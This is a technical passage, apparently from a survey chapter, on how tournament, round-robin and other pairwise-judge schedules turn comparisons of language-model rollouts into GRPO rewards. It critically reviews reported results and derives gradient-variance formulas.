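In a knockout, a rollout can't recover from an early upset. Suppose seed 2 is the second-best of eight rollouts and beats seed 7 four times out of five. In one group out of five, it loses in the first round and can finish no higher than fifth, however well it did in the seeding. That rank is below the middle, so its advantage is negative and the update makes the second-best rollout less likely. In a round robin, the same defeat would be only one of its seven results.

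The bracket also ranks the lower half coarsely. Each first-round loser normally has only two results, one against the greedy rollout and one against its first-round opponent. First-round opponents differ in strength, since seed 8 faces seed 1 while seed 5 faces seed 4, and a judge that sees two rollouts side by side may score the weaker one lower when the other is excellent. These problems matter in GRPO because every rank enters the update, and the bottom four carry as much weight as the top four.

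The four travel plans show how large these losses are. The figures below use invented win probabilities for the judge and assume one verdict per match. The brackets have two semi-finals and a final, and plans that tie count as half right.

| Schedule | Verdicts | Plan A ranked first | Pairs of plans in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bracket, random draw | 3 | 57% | 68% |
| One bracket, A meets B in the first round | 3 | 55% | 60% |
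| One bracket, seeded in the true order | 3 | 61% | 74% |
| Two random brackets, one point per win | 6 | 58% | 72% |
| Round robin | 6 | 57% | 74% |

A random bracket finds the best plan as often as a round robin does, with half the verdicts. It is clearly worse at ordering all four plans, which matters more for training. The share of pairs in the right order depends heavily on the draw, and falls to 60 per cent when A and B meet in the first round. Perfect seeding raises it to the level of the round robin, but requires knowing the true order, which the tournament is meant to find. The practical question is how much of this benefit remains when the seeds come from a few noisy comparisons.

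### ArenaRL's comparison of schedules

Zhang and colleagues compared the schedules on Open-Travel, the travel-planning benchmark they also used to test the greedy anchor. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on example solutions, then trained it with groups of eight rollouts. The scores are win rates against a fixed set of reference answers, averaged over two judges. The last column is the average of the other four kinds of task.

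| Schedule | Comparisons | Mean win rate | Searching for nearby places | Other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.4 | 29.7 | 13.1 |
| Anchor ranking | 7 | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Swiss rounds | 12 | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

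The seeded bracket's mean score is within half a point of the round robin's, with half as many comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues chose it for their main experiments. But the ranking of the schedules comes almost entirely from one task, the search for nearby places, as did the greedy anchor's shortfall against all pairs. On the other four tasks, all five schedules score within a point and a half of each other, and the seeded bracket scores lowest. The choice of the 50 test requests can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 41 and 70 per cent on the search task, but two training runs with the same schedule might also differ a good deal.

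The near-tie between the seeded bracket and the round robin is also uncertain. With 250 test requests, chance alone gives each mean a standard error of roughly two to three points, so the bracket could be several points worse or better than the round robin.

Double elimination uses the same number of comparisons as the seeded bracket, but the two differ in both format and draw, so the results don't show whether seeding made the difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute double elimination's weaker result to the lack of good seeds, which is plausible given how much harm an unlucky draw does in the travel example. Testing this would require a single-elimination bracket with a random draw or a double-elimination bracket with seeds. The table also reports the performance of the trained models, not the accuracy of the rankings, so it only indirectly supports their claim that the seeded bracket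 estimates advantages almost as accurately as a round robin. A more direct test would be to run both schedules on the same groups of rollouts and count how often their rankings agree.

The low result for Swiss rounds is somewhat surprising, because every rollout plays three matches, whether it ranks in the upper or lower half. Three matches may be too few. Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba research group behind ArenaRL, has released code for all five schedules, so other researchers can repeat the comparison with more runs.

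### Shuffled brackets in Tournament-GRPO

A developer can run several brackets with different random draws and add up the results, instead of seeding one bracket. A good rollout that meets a strong opponent early in one bracket will probably have an easier start in the next. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a model to write research reports using web search.

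For each prompt, the policy writes eight reports. The procedure shuffles them and divides them into contests of two or four. A judge reads all the reports in a contest together, along with a rubric for the prompt, and picks a fixed number of winners. Each winner earns a point and advances to the next round, where the remaining reports are shuffled again. The tournament stops when few enough reports remain, then restarts with all eight. After the last repeat, the procedure rescales each report's total points to run from 0 to 1 within the group and uses the result as its reward.

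If each contest has two reports and one winner, a tournament of eight reports takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 judge calls. If each contest has four reports and two winners, it takes three calls, two in the first round and one to reduce the four remaining reports to two. These calls are longer because the judge has to read four reports in each.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the judge was a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. The scores below are for two-way contests on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research tasks. The training judge also graded the benchmark, except in one column, which Qwen3-30B graded.

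| Schedule | Judge calls per prompt | Training time (hours) | Score after first epoch | Same models, different judge | Score after second epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 88.59 | 46.25 | 35.50 | 50.57 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 59.65 | 42.40 | 38.64 | 50.20 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 62.91 | 51.01 | 42.02 | 52.96 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 67.77 | 52.28 | 38.71 | 47.81 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73.05 | 46.33 | 43.06 | 55.04 |
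| 8 tournaments | 56 | – | 46.98 | – | 53.84 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise their result for three tournaments. After one epoch (one pass through the training prompts), the three-tournament method scored 52.28, compared with 46.25 for the all-pairs method. It also used a quarter fewer judge calls and took 67.77 hours instead of 88.59.

This result looks too good for a schedule that collects less information. In the travel example, two shuffled brackets use as many comparisons as a round robin and order the plans slightly less well. Repeated brackets also repeat some matches, while every comparison in a round robin covers a new pair. A better ranking is therefore unlikely to explain the six points. The way the reward is distributed may be part of the explanation, because a single tournament of eight gives points only to the top four (3, 2, 1 and 1), whereas win rates spread more evenly.

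Chance could also explain these results. The scores rise and fall irregularly as the number of tournaments increases, whereas they should rise and then level off if more tournaments give a steadier ranking. Three tournaments gave the best result after the first epoch and the worst after the second, when that model had fallen behind the all-pairs one. With contests of four, the scores after the first epoch were 48.79, 49.99, 42.60, 49.90 and 41.17 for one, two, three, four and eight tournaments. The eight-tournament model, which scored lowest there, reached 55.09 after the second epoch, the highest score of all.

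Yang and colleagues interpret these swings as an interaction between the tournament's structure and the stage of training. They suggest that sharp contests between two reports help early on, while larger contests with several winners help once the reports have become similar. That might explain a gradual shift between the two kinds of contest, but it doesn't explain why, with four reports per contest, three tournaments did so much worse than both two and four after both epochs.

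Each setting had only one run, and the ten settings show how unreliable a single run can be. After the first epoch, they average 47.1 points with a standard deviation of 3.9. If all ten were equally good and differed only by luck, the best would typically score about six points above the average, and it actually scored five above. The average setting beats the all-pairs method by only 0.9 points after the first epoch and 1.2 after the second, and the all-pairs result also comes from a single run that could have scored several points higher or lower.

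Some of the evidence does favour the tournaments. A judge not used in training scored all four of the tournament models it graded three to eight points above the all-pairs model, so the lead over that particular model doesn't depend on the training judge. It ranked the tournament models differently, though, with four repeats first and three repeats only slightly ahead of one. Yang and colleagues repeated this evaluation three times, and the scores varied by no more than about a tenth of a point. This shows that the grading is stable, but not whether training the models again would give similar results. On HealthBench-Professional, a benchmark of medical questions, the tournament models had no lead, with the four averaging 51.6 and the all-pairs model scoring 51.7.

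Four tournaments take 28 judge calls, exactly as many as comparing all pairs, yet that run was 15.5 hours shorter. That is three quarters of the 20.8 hours that the three-tournament run saved, so most of the time saved comes from something other than fewer judge calls. Moving from scores to comparisons increases the running time far more than any choice of schedule does. The runs with pointwise scores took 11.5 hours on average, about a fifth of the time for even a single tournament per prompt.

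### Later tests against all pairs

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later found the opposite when training Qwen3-8B on general requests with groups of eight rollouts. Ranking the rollouts by their results over all pairs gave an average of 61.49 on four benchmarks, against 57.82 for Tournament-GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Yang and colleagues had used, the averages were 47.67 for all pairs and 46.58 for Tournament-GRPO.

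Shen and colleagues also tested a method they call ArenaRL, but they replaced the bracket with a full round robin in both orders, so its score of 58.62 is not evidence about seeded brackets. This version takes 56 judge calls per prompt, yet it finished nearly three points behind the other all-pairs ranking, which takes 28. The main difference was that one judge scored both rollouts and the other only named a winner, so the form of the verdict may matter as much as the choice of pairs.

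### Schedules that don't wait for the whole group

Rollouts of the same prompt can take very different amounts of time, especially when the policy reasons at length, and a bracket can't start until the slowest has finished. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by judging each rollout as it arrives. The second rollout is compared with the first, the third with both, and every later one with the best, the median and the worst so far. This takes at most 1 + 2 + 5 × 3 = 18 comparisons for eight rollouts and 42 for sixteen, where a full round robin would take 120.

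Matches against three opponents place a rollout roughly on the current ladder. A simple win rate would be unfair, because an early rollout that stays at the top keeps being matched against new rollouts, while one in the middle may play only a few matches. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit Bradley–Terry strengths to the results, which accounts for the strength of each opponent.

They tested the schedule on mathematics and science problems with known answers, using the judge only for groups in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, where the usual reward gives no signal. The average score on six benchmarks was 53.9, compared with 53.5 for a round robin. The round robin used plain win rates, so the two setups differed in conversion as well as schedule. Results also varied by benchmark: the round robin led by 66.7 to 63.5 on the AIME 2024 competition but trailed by 54.6 to 59.0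 on AIME 2026. Still, this is a second case in which a schedule with about two thirds of the comparisons or fewer shows no measurable loss on average.

Using opponents written before training also removes the wait. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, compared each of eight rollouts with eight fixed answers from a reference model, and separately ran a round robin among the rollouts. The model trained against the fixed answers scored 39.4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 after 10.6 hours of training, and the model trained with the round robin scored 38.7 after 13.2 hours. Wang and colleagues present fixed answers as the more efficient schedule, but here that schedule needed 64 comparisons per prompt and the round robin needed 28. With eight rollouts, using fixed answers saves comparisons only if there are three or fewer of them. Training may still have been faster because each rollout could go to the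 judge as soon as it was finished.

*Tournament Style RL* describes a similar schedule, which compares each rollout with every answer in a small fixed set that spans a range of quality. A rollout that beats all the weak answers can still lose to the strong ones, so the set separates better rollouts from worse ones for longer than a single reference would. The method outperformed existing ones on four subjective tasks with two different models, and blind human comparisons also favoured it.

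### When a cheaper schedule pays off

With groups of eight, the evidence for leaving out comparisons is mixed. The seeded bracket and the live schedule of Zhou and colleagues roughly matched a round robin. The shuffled tournaments did better than all pairs in the paper that introduced them, but worse in a later paper with three of the same authors. No experiment included enough repeated training runs to detect a difference of one or two points. A developer with enough compute for all 28 comparisons per prompt has little reason to leave any out, particularly since a round robin doesn't require choosing which pairs to compare and runs in a single stage.

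Brackets make more sense when the number of comparisons is fixed but the group size can change. A seeded bracket for sixteen rollouts takes 30 comparisons, about as many as a round robin for eight. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the group to sixteen with the seeded bracket, the mean win rate rose from 32.5 to 41.8, a larger difference than any between the schedules at size eight. However, the larger group requires generating twice as many rollouts, and they didn't run a round robin with sixteen, so we don't know how much worse the bracket is than a round robin at that size.

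## Turning wins and losses into a training signal

To update the policy, the developer must first convert the match results into one reward per rollout, from which GRPO computes the advantages. GRPO standardises the rewards, which removes their overall level and scale, so the choice of conversion affects only how the rollouts are spaced relative to each other.

### Five conversions

The simplest method scores a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Writing-Zero does this with one random anchor per group and uses this score as the advantage, without standardising it.

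When each rollout meets every other, its share of wins can serve as the reward, with a tie counted as half:

$$r_i=\frac{\text{wins of rollout } i}{G-1}$$

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* uses this reward. ArenaRL keeps only the final ranking. Zhang and colleagues number the ranks from 0 for the best rollout to $G-1$ for the worst, space the rewards evenly and then standardise them:

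$$r_i=1-\frac{\mathrm{rank}_i}{G-1},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.373, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

Tournament-GRPO rescales each rollout's total points $s_i$ to run from 0 to 1. If the lowest total in the group is $a$ and the highest is $b$, the reward is

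$$r_i=\frac{s_i-a}{b-a}.$$

This rescaling matters only because Yang and colleagues add a reward for correct formatting. Without that reward, GRPO would compute the same advantages from the raw points.

The last conversion fits Bradley–Terry strengths, which take into account whom each rollout played. *CO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that ranks language models on optimisation problems, starts with a strength $\theta_i$ of 1 for every competitor and repeats the update

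$$\theta_i\leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}/(\theta_i+\theta_j)},$$

where $W_i$ is the number of wins, with ties counted as half, and $n_{ij}$ the number of matches between $i$ and $j$. Suppose the four travel plans finish a round robin with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. The first pass gives strengths of 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0, but further passes never settle, because no finite strength is high enough for a plan that never loses. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks data-science agents by human preference, solves this with a penalty on large strengths. It writes $\beta_i=\log\theta_i$, requires the $\beta_i$ to add up to zero, and minimises

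$$-\sum_{\text{matches}}\log\sigma(\beta_{\text{winner}}-\beta_{\text{loser}})+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\beta_i^2.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the best plan gets a $\beta$ of 0.80, and with $\lambda=0.1$ it gets 2.29. Standardising removes nearly all of this difference, leaving advantages of 1.34 and 1.35. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), which uses a judge to choose between candidate code patches, discards the size of the strengths and keeps only their order, because the size also varies with the number and layout of the comparisons. (*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits penalised strengths for software agents, separately for each group of attempts with the same outcome.)

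After a full round robin, the fitted strengths always rank rollouts in order of wins, so the extra work is useful only when the schedule is uneven. Take a knockout in which A beats B, C beats D, and A beats C in the final. The conversions give these advantages:

| Conversion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, or share of matches won | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Ranks, if B's scores were higher than D's | +1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −1.34 |
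| Bradley–Terry strengths with λ = 1 | +1.59 | −0.71 | +0.10 | −0.98 |

The two semi-final losers, B and D, get equal points. Bradley–Terry rates B slightly higher because B lost to A, the eventual winner, while D lost to a plan that A then beat. Their ranks differ by a full step, based only on the judge's scores.

Tie-breaks can change the sign of an advantage. Suppose A, B and C each win two matches in a round robin and D wins none. Win rates give A, B and C an advantage of +0.58 each. If the developer instead ranks the rollouts and breaks the tie by average score, as Zhang and colleagues do for rollouts knocked out in the same round, the one placed third gets −0.45, even though its average score may be only a few hundredths of a point lower. Giving each tied rollout the average of their ranks restores the advantage of +0.58 for all three.

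### What ranks discard

Four ranks without ties always give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, even if the plans are almost identical. Under GRPO, four evenly spaced scores already give these advantages however small the gaps are, but ranks also discard uneven spacing. If a judge scores four plans 0.95, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, pointwise GRPO gives the first an advantage of +1.73 and makes the other three less likely. Ranks give the second plan +0.45, so training reinforces a plan that scored only 0.02 above the worst one.

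Discarding the gaps helps when they are unreliable. If the 0.95 is a fluke, using ranks limits its influence. Ranks are also unaffected if a judge uses the top of its scale more often than the bottom.

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off with conventional reward models. They argue that these models learn which answer is better more reliably than how much better it is. Their method ranks the eight rollouts in a group by score and assigns evenly spaced advantages from +2 to −2. They used GPT-5 to compare answers from an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way with answers from one trained by GRPO for the same number of steps. The model trained on ranks won 52 to 61 per cent of comparisons on summarisation and 46 to 59 per cent on chat, depending on the stage of training and the sampling temperature. It also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half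 the steps.

Some of this speed may come from larger updates. GRPO's advantages have a mean square of 1, while the evenly spaced ones have a mean square of $4(G+1)/(3(G-1))$, or 1.71 for a group of eight. The evenly spaced advantages are therefore about 1.3 times as large, which has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. Choi and colleagues note that their method moves away from the reference model faster. Standardising the ranks, as ArenaRL does, would show how much of the gain comes from ranking.

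Noisy verdicts restore part of the lost information about margins. When the judge in the rail trip example gives one verdict per pair, plan A sometimes loses, and its advantage under standardised win rates averages about 0.83 over many groups instead of 1.34. The closer the plans are in quality, the more often the judge reverses their order, and the smaller this average becomes. If the judge tossed a coin for each pair, every plan's advantage would average zero over many groups, but any single group would still produce a full-sized update. The six tosses would even give a clean order of 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins in 24 of the 64 possible outcomes. Averaging over groups does not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for a confident tone.

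### Groups in which every rollout is bad

If all four plans exceed the traveller's budget, one of them still comes first, receives +1.34 and becomes more likely. A pointwise judge could prevent this update by scoring all four plans zero, but a judge that compares plans directly rarely calls a tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that used only about 20 different scores left 66.5 per cent of pairs tied. Direct comparison left 3.9 per cent tied in a test on 7,000 pairs.

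Reinforcing the least bad rollout can still be useful. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues skipped the usual fine-tuning on example solutions and trained Qwen3-8B directly with ArenaRL. On the task of searching for nearby places, the model's score rose from 0 to a peak of 71 per cent after 160 steps. The winners of the early groups must have been poor, yet reinforcing them taught the model to use its tools. Reinforcing the least bad rollout is riskier when the bad rollouts all share the same fault.

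A developer can add a reward for anything a program can check. Yang and colleagues give each report an extra point if it follows the required format. Because the tournament reward runs from 0 to 1, a badly formatted winner can at best tie with a correctly formatted report that scored 0 in the tournament. If plan A wins the knockout above but is the only plan to break the format, its total reward is 1, against 1.5 for C and 1 each for B and D, and its advantage falls from +1.51 to −0.58. If all four plans break the format, none gets the extra point and A's advantage stays at +1.51.

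Skipping the group solves this problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JoyInside-VLM-Agent*, do so when training a model that controls robots and smart toys. If every candidate in a group fails a hard check by a program, they neither rank the group nor update the policy on it. Otherwise, several judges each rank all the candidates, with ties allowed. The procedure averages their rankings into one and converts a candidate's final rank $k$ into the reward

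$$0.3+0.7\,\frac{G-k}{G-1},$$

where the best rank is 1 and tied candidates share their average rank. This reward makes up 30 per cent of the total, alongside a score for the quality of each reasoning step (40 per cent) and one for keeping to the user's current goal (30 per cent). The total is then multiplied by factors for format and length. The floor of 0.3 would cancel out if ranking were the only reward. Here it gives the format and length factors something to reduce, even for the candidate in last place.

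Hard checks can't catch a plan that is within budget but dull. A group of four dull plans still has a winner, so detecting that all four are dull requires a standard from outside the group. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues don't judge convergence by the tournament reward and instead measure progress with separate tests.

### Dropping verdicts that change with the order

Since judges seldom declare ties, a developer may have to infer them. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, do this by showing each pair to the judge in both orders. Their method has five steps:

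1. It splits the group at random into pairs, so each rollout has one opponent.
2. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and must pick a winner each time.
3. If the verdict changes, both rollouts drop out of the update. If all pairs drop out, the prompt has no effect.
4. A consistent loser receives $-\gamma$. A consistent winner receives $\gamma$ times the length of the shortest winner in the group divided by its own length, so a winner twice as long as the shortest one gets half the reward.
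5. Each remaining rollout receives a bonus for differing in meaning from others in the group, and GRPO standardises the totals.

For a group of eight, this takes eight calls to the judge. The filter removes pairs that the judge decides purely by position. It also reduces random errors. If the judge prefers plan A to plan B 70 per cent of the time, independently in each order, 58 per cent of such pairs pass the filter and A wins 84 per cent of them. But when the two plans are equally good, half the pairs pass by chance. The filter also can't detect a bias towards tone.

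Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, and the bonus in step 5 counteracts this. An embedding model converts each rollout into a vector that represents its meaning. The method measures each vector's distance from the average of its subgroup and rescales the distances to run from 0 to 1. If the distances hardly vary, no rollout in the subgroup gets a bonus.

Cao and colleagues trained small models to play characters in conversation. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model include two ablations. The last column gives the number of clusters of meaning among answers to the same prompt.

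| Training | Style of the character | Basic answer quality | Knowledge of the role | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 3.11 | 4.20 | 3.28 |
| GRPO with pointwise rewards | 4.88 | 2.51 | 4.79 | 1.98 |
| Pointwise rewards and diversity bonus | 4.22 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 7.67 |
| Comparisons only | 4.97 | 2.81 | 4.90 | 1.84 |
| Comparisons and diversity bonus | 4.99 | 2.60 | 4.93 | 2.27 |

Cao and colleagues conclude from the ablations that comparisons are critical, because quality drops sharply when pointwise rewards replace them. But in that run the diversity bonus seems to have overwhelmed the pointwise reward. A fairer test is to compare the two versions without a bonus, where comparisons raise scores by about 0.1 on style and role knowledge and 0.3 on basic quality. Adding the bonus then increases the number of clusters by 0.43 and lowers basic quality by 0.21 points. Across the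 three models they trained, the full method produced 15, 26 and 47 per cent more clusters than GRPO, though always fewer than the untrained model. No version kept the pairs whose verdict changed, so the benefit of dropping them is unknown.

### Pairwise advantages without a pairwise judge

Some methods with "pairwise" in their description never ask a judge to compare anything. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LamPO*, start from ordinary rewards on mathematics and science questions: one point for a correct answer, plus a bonus for overlap with the wording of a reference solution. They then compute the advantage from the gaps between rewards:

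$$A_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(R_i-R_j)\,\sigma\!\Big(\frac{s_i-s_j}{\tau}\Big),\qquad s_i=\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)$$

The weight $\sigma$ is close to 1 if the policy assigns rollout $i$ a much higher probability than rollout $j$, and close to 0 in the opposite case. The temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight changes.

Yuan and colleagues argue that GRPO loses information by comparing each rollout only with the group's average. But splitting the advantage into pairs restores nothing by itself. If every weight is one half, the sum becomes

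$$A_i=\frac{G}{2(G-1)}\big(R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)\big),$$

which is GRPO's advantage before the division by the standard deviation, times a constant. Any difference in the ranking of the advantages must therefore come from the weights.

Suppose one rollout is right and another wrong, and the log-probability of the right one is higher by 3. With $\tau=1.5$, this pair adds 0.88 to the right rollout's sum and subtracts 0.12 from the wrong one's. If the wrong rollout is more probable by the same amount, the pair adds 0.12 and subtracts 0.88. The method thus mainly reinforces right answers that are already probable under the policy and suppresses wrong answers that are probable. A rare right answer gets little credit, which seems undesirable if the aim is to discover new solutions. Length also affects the weights, because a longer rollout multiplies more token probabilities and so usually has a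 lower overall probability.

*LambdaPO* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents nearly the same method. In its formula, the better rollout's weight rises towards 1 as the policy comes to favour that rollout. This contradicts the paper's explanation that a pair contributes less once the policy favours the better rollout, so that training concentrates on unresolved cases.

In LamPO's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 53.6 over four benchmarks when trained with LamPO and 51.4 with GRPO. For two larger models, the average was 1.5 to 1.7 points higher with LamPO. Without the overlap bonus, Qwen3-1.7B still scored about three points higher than with GRPO on AIME 2024, but no higher on MATH-500 (89.2 against 89.3).

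LamPO's comparison with other methods is unreliable. The scores it lists for SimpleRL-Zoo, PRIME and RLPR are identical on all four benchmarks to those that LambdaPO lists for its own method at temperatures of 0.5, 2 and 5. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one of the two tables is probably mislabelled.

A developer could use win rates as the rewards $R_i$ and apply the same weights to an open-ended task, but neither paper tries this. Yuan and colleagues warn that reward gaps may amplify errors when the rewards are noisy or subjective.

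## How comparisons within a group reduce variance

Each policy update is an estimate from a small sample, and chance can affect it in three ways. The policy may happen to write three weak travel plans and one strong one. The judge may get a verdict wrong. The environment may also differ between rollouts, for example if a search tool times out while the policy is working on plan B but not on plan A.

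The third premise is that many comparisons make the training signal less noisy, but extra comparisons can reduce only the noise that comes from the judge. They can't undo the effect of Plan B's failed search, which made the text worse before the judge read it.

### The gradient as an average over pairs

Write $S_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ for the direction in parameter space that makes rollout $i$ more likely. (Statisticians call it the score function, but it has nothing to do with a judge's scores.) If the baseline for each rollout is the average reward of the others, the gradient estimate for one prompt is

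$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_i S_i\Big(r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j\Big)=\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}S_i\,(r_i-r_j).$$

Every pair appears twice in the last sum, once as $S_i(r_i-r_j)$ and once as $S_j(r_j-r_i)$. Adding the two gives $(S_i-S_j)(r_i-r_j)$, so

$$\hat g=\binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(S_i-S_j)(r_i-r_j).$$

Zhou and colleagues derived this U-statistic form of the GRPO gradient. Plans A and D, with scores of 0.87 and 0.84, contribute $0.015\,(S_A-S_D)$, which makes A more likely and D less likely. GRPO therefore compares rollouts in pairs even when the judge scores them one at a time. A pairwise judge replaces only the last factor, the difference between two scores, with a verdict.

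### How large the error is

The pair form allows an exact formula for the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimated gradient and the true one. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, refine the version that Zhou and colleagues derived. For a batch of $B$ prompts with $G$ rollouts each,

$$\text{error}=\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}.$$

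The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt. The constant $c_2$ is the variance that a single rollout would contribute if the developer knew the prompt's expected reward and used it as the baseline. The last term is the extra variance from estimating that expected reward from the other rollouts.

Estimating the baseline adds little error except in very small groups. On five reasoning tasks, Gong and colleagues measured $c_3/c_2$ at between 0.91 and 1.01. At a ratio of 0.92, estimating the baseline increases the error from sampling rollouts by 31 per cent in groups of four, 13 per cent in groups of eight and 1.5 per cent in groups of 64. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern when they measured gradients for three versions of a half-billion-parameter model on 500 arithmetic questions. At a group size of eight, GRPO's error was already close to that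 of the ideal baseline, and at 32 or 64 the two were nearly indistinguishable. Using no baseline gave the largest error in every case.

Using every pair also reduces the error from sampling rollouts. If each rollout appeared in only one pair, this error would be $(c_2+c_3)/(BG)$, or about 1.7 times as large for groups of eight. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a visual agent trained on sets of nearly identical photographs with different correct answers. A rollout gets more weight if the agent also answers correctly for the other photographs. Averaging over all combinations of rollouts gives the same expected gradient as any fixed matching, and the variance is never higher. In both cases the extra combinations reuse existing rewards, whereas a pairwise judge needs another call for each additional pair.

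### The best group size for a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can afford $N=BG$ rollouts per step. Larger groups then mean fewer prompts. Multiplying the error by $N$ gives

$$c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G-1}.$$

The first term grows with the group size and the last term shrinks, so the error is lowest at $G^*=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. This optimum depends on how much prompts differ relative to how much rollouts for the same prompt differ, not on the budget.

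Gong and colleagues estimated the ratio on three kinds of synthetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and DAPO-Math-17k, after 150 training steps. The last two columns, calculated from their ratios and the formula, show how much error other group sizes add.

| Training task | $c_3/c_1$ | Best group size | Extra error with groups of 8 | Extra error with groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
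| Base conversion | 7 | 4 | 20% | 420% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6 | 1% | 134% |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7 | 0% | 87% |
| GSM8K | 291 | 18 | 4% | 10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507 | 24 | 6% | 4% |

The error changes little near the optimal group size. Groups of eight, the size used in most of the experiments with pairwise judges, come within 6 per cent of the minimum error on four of the five tasks. But the ratios could be quite different for open-ended tasks, where nobody seems to have measured them.

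Such a flat optimum is hard to find by training models. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 1,024 rollouts per step, five times for each group size from 4 to 128. Groups of 32 did best at all but the earliest checkpoint, but most of the differences were within the range of chance. The formula agrees, since it gives groups of 32 only about 2 per cent more error than groups of 18. On the MATH benchmark, with a larger model and one run per setting, accuracy ranged from 74.9 to 78.2 per cent with no clear trend. The best size was 64 for the two smaller budgets and 128 for the largest. (ArenaRL's gain from doubling its groups is a different matter, because it doubled the number of rollouts as well.)

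Zhou and colleagues call the best group size universal because it doesn't depend on the budget or the number of steps. But the constants depend on the policy, which changes during training. Gong and colleagues found that the best size changes with it, so they estimate it at steps 0, 25 and 50, and every 50 steps after that, using a small extra sample of prompts and rollouts.

Correcting the estimate of $c_1$ for bias normally improves accuracy, but because $c_1$ is small, the correction can make the estimate zero or negative, and the rule then picks the largest group size allowed. Gong and colleagues instead add a penalty for uncertainty, which discourages very large groups unless the sample clearly supports them. In tests that varied the size of the extra sample, the penalty gave a lower average gradient error than the two simpler estimates in 27 of 30 settings.

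The gain in the trained models was smaller. With the adaptive rule, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 45.1 per cent on ten mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.2, 41.4 and 44.5 for fixed groups of 16, 32 and 64. The three-point dip at 32 suggests that random variation in training has a larger effect than the adaptive rule, which gained 0.6 points over the best fixed size. Training with the adaptive rule also took 7 to 10 per cent longer across the tasks that were timed.

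The formula leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the clipping of probability ratios and the KL penalty. Zhou and colleagues extend parts of their theory to include these, but Gong and colleagues leave extending theirs to future work.

### Putting verdicts in place of rewards

Zhou and colleagues' result doesn't directly cover win rates, because it assumes that each rollout earns its reward independently of the others, whereas one rollout's win is another's loss. The same algebra works if it starts from the verdicts. The derivation needs four assumptions:

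- The rollouts are independent samples from the current policy.
- The judge compares every pair, and the developer records one result $v_{ij}$ for it: 1 if rollout $i$ wins, 0 if it loses and one half for a tie. This makes $v_{ji}=1-v_{ij}$.
- Over many repetitions, the result for a pair averages $P(y_i\succ y_j)$, whatever else is in the group.
- The developer takes one gradient step per batch and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

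Each match gives out exactly one point. A round robin therefore gives out $G(G-1)/2$ points to $G$ rollouts that play $G-1$ matches each, and the average win rate is always one half. Ordinary GRPO has to estimate its baseline, but here the developer knows it before the judge has read anything. Let $w_i$ be the win rate of rollout $i$. Then

$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_i S_i\Big(w_i-\frac12\Big)=\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}S_i\Big(v_{ij}-\frac12\Big).$$

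Combining the two appearances of each pair as before gives

$$\hat g=\binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(S_i-S_j)\Big(v_{ij}-\frac12\Big).$$

If A beats D, the pair contributes $\tfrac14(S_A-S_D)$. If D wins, the contribution has the opposite sign.

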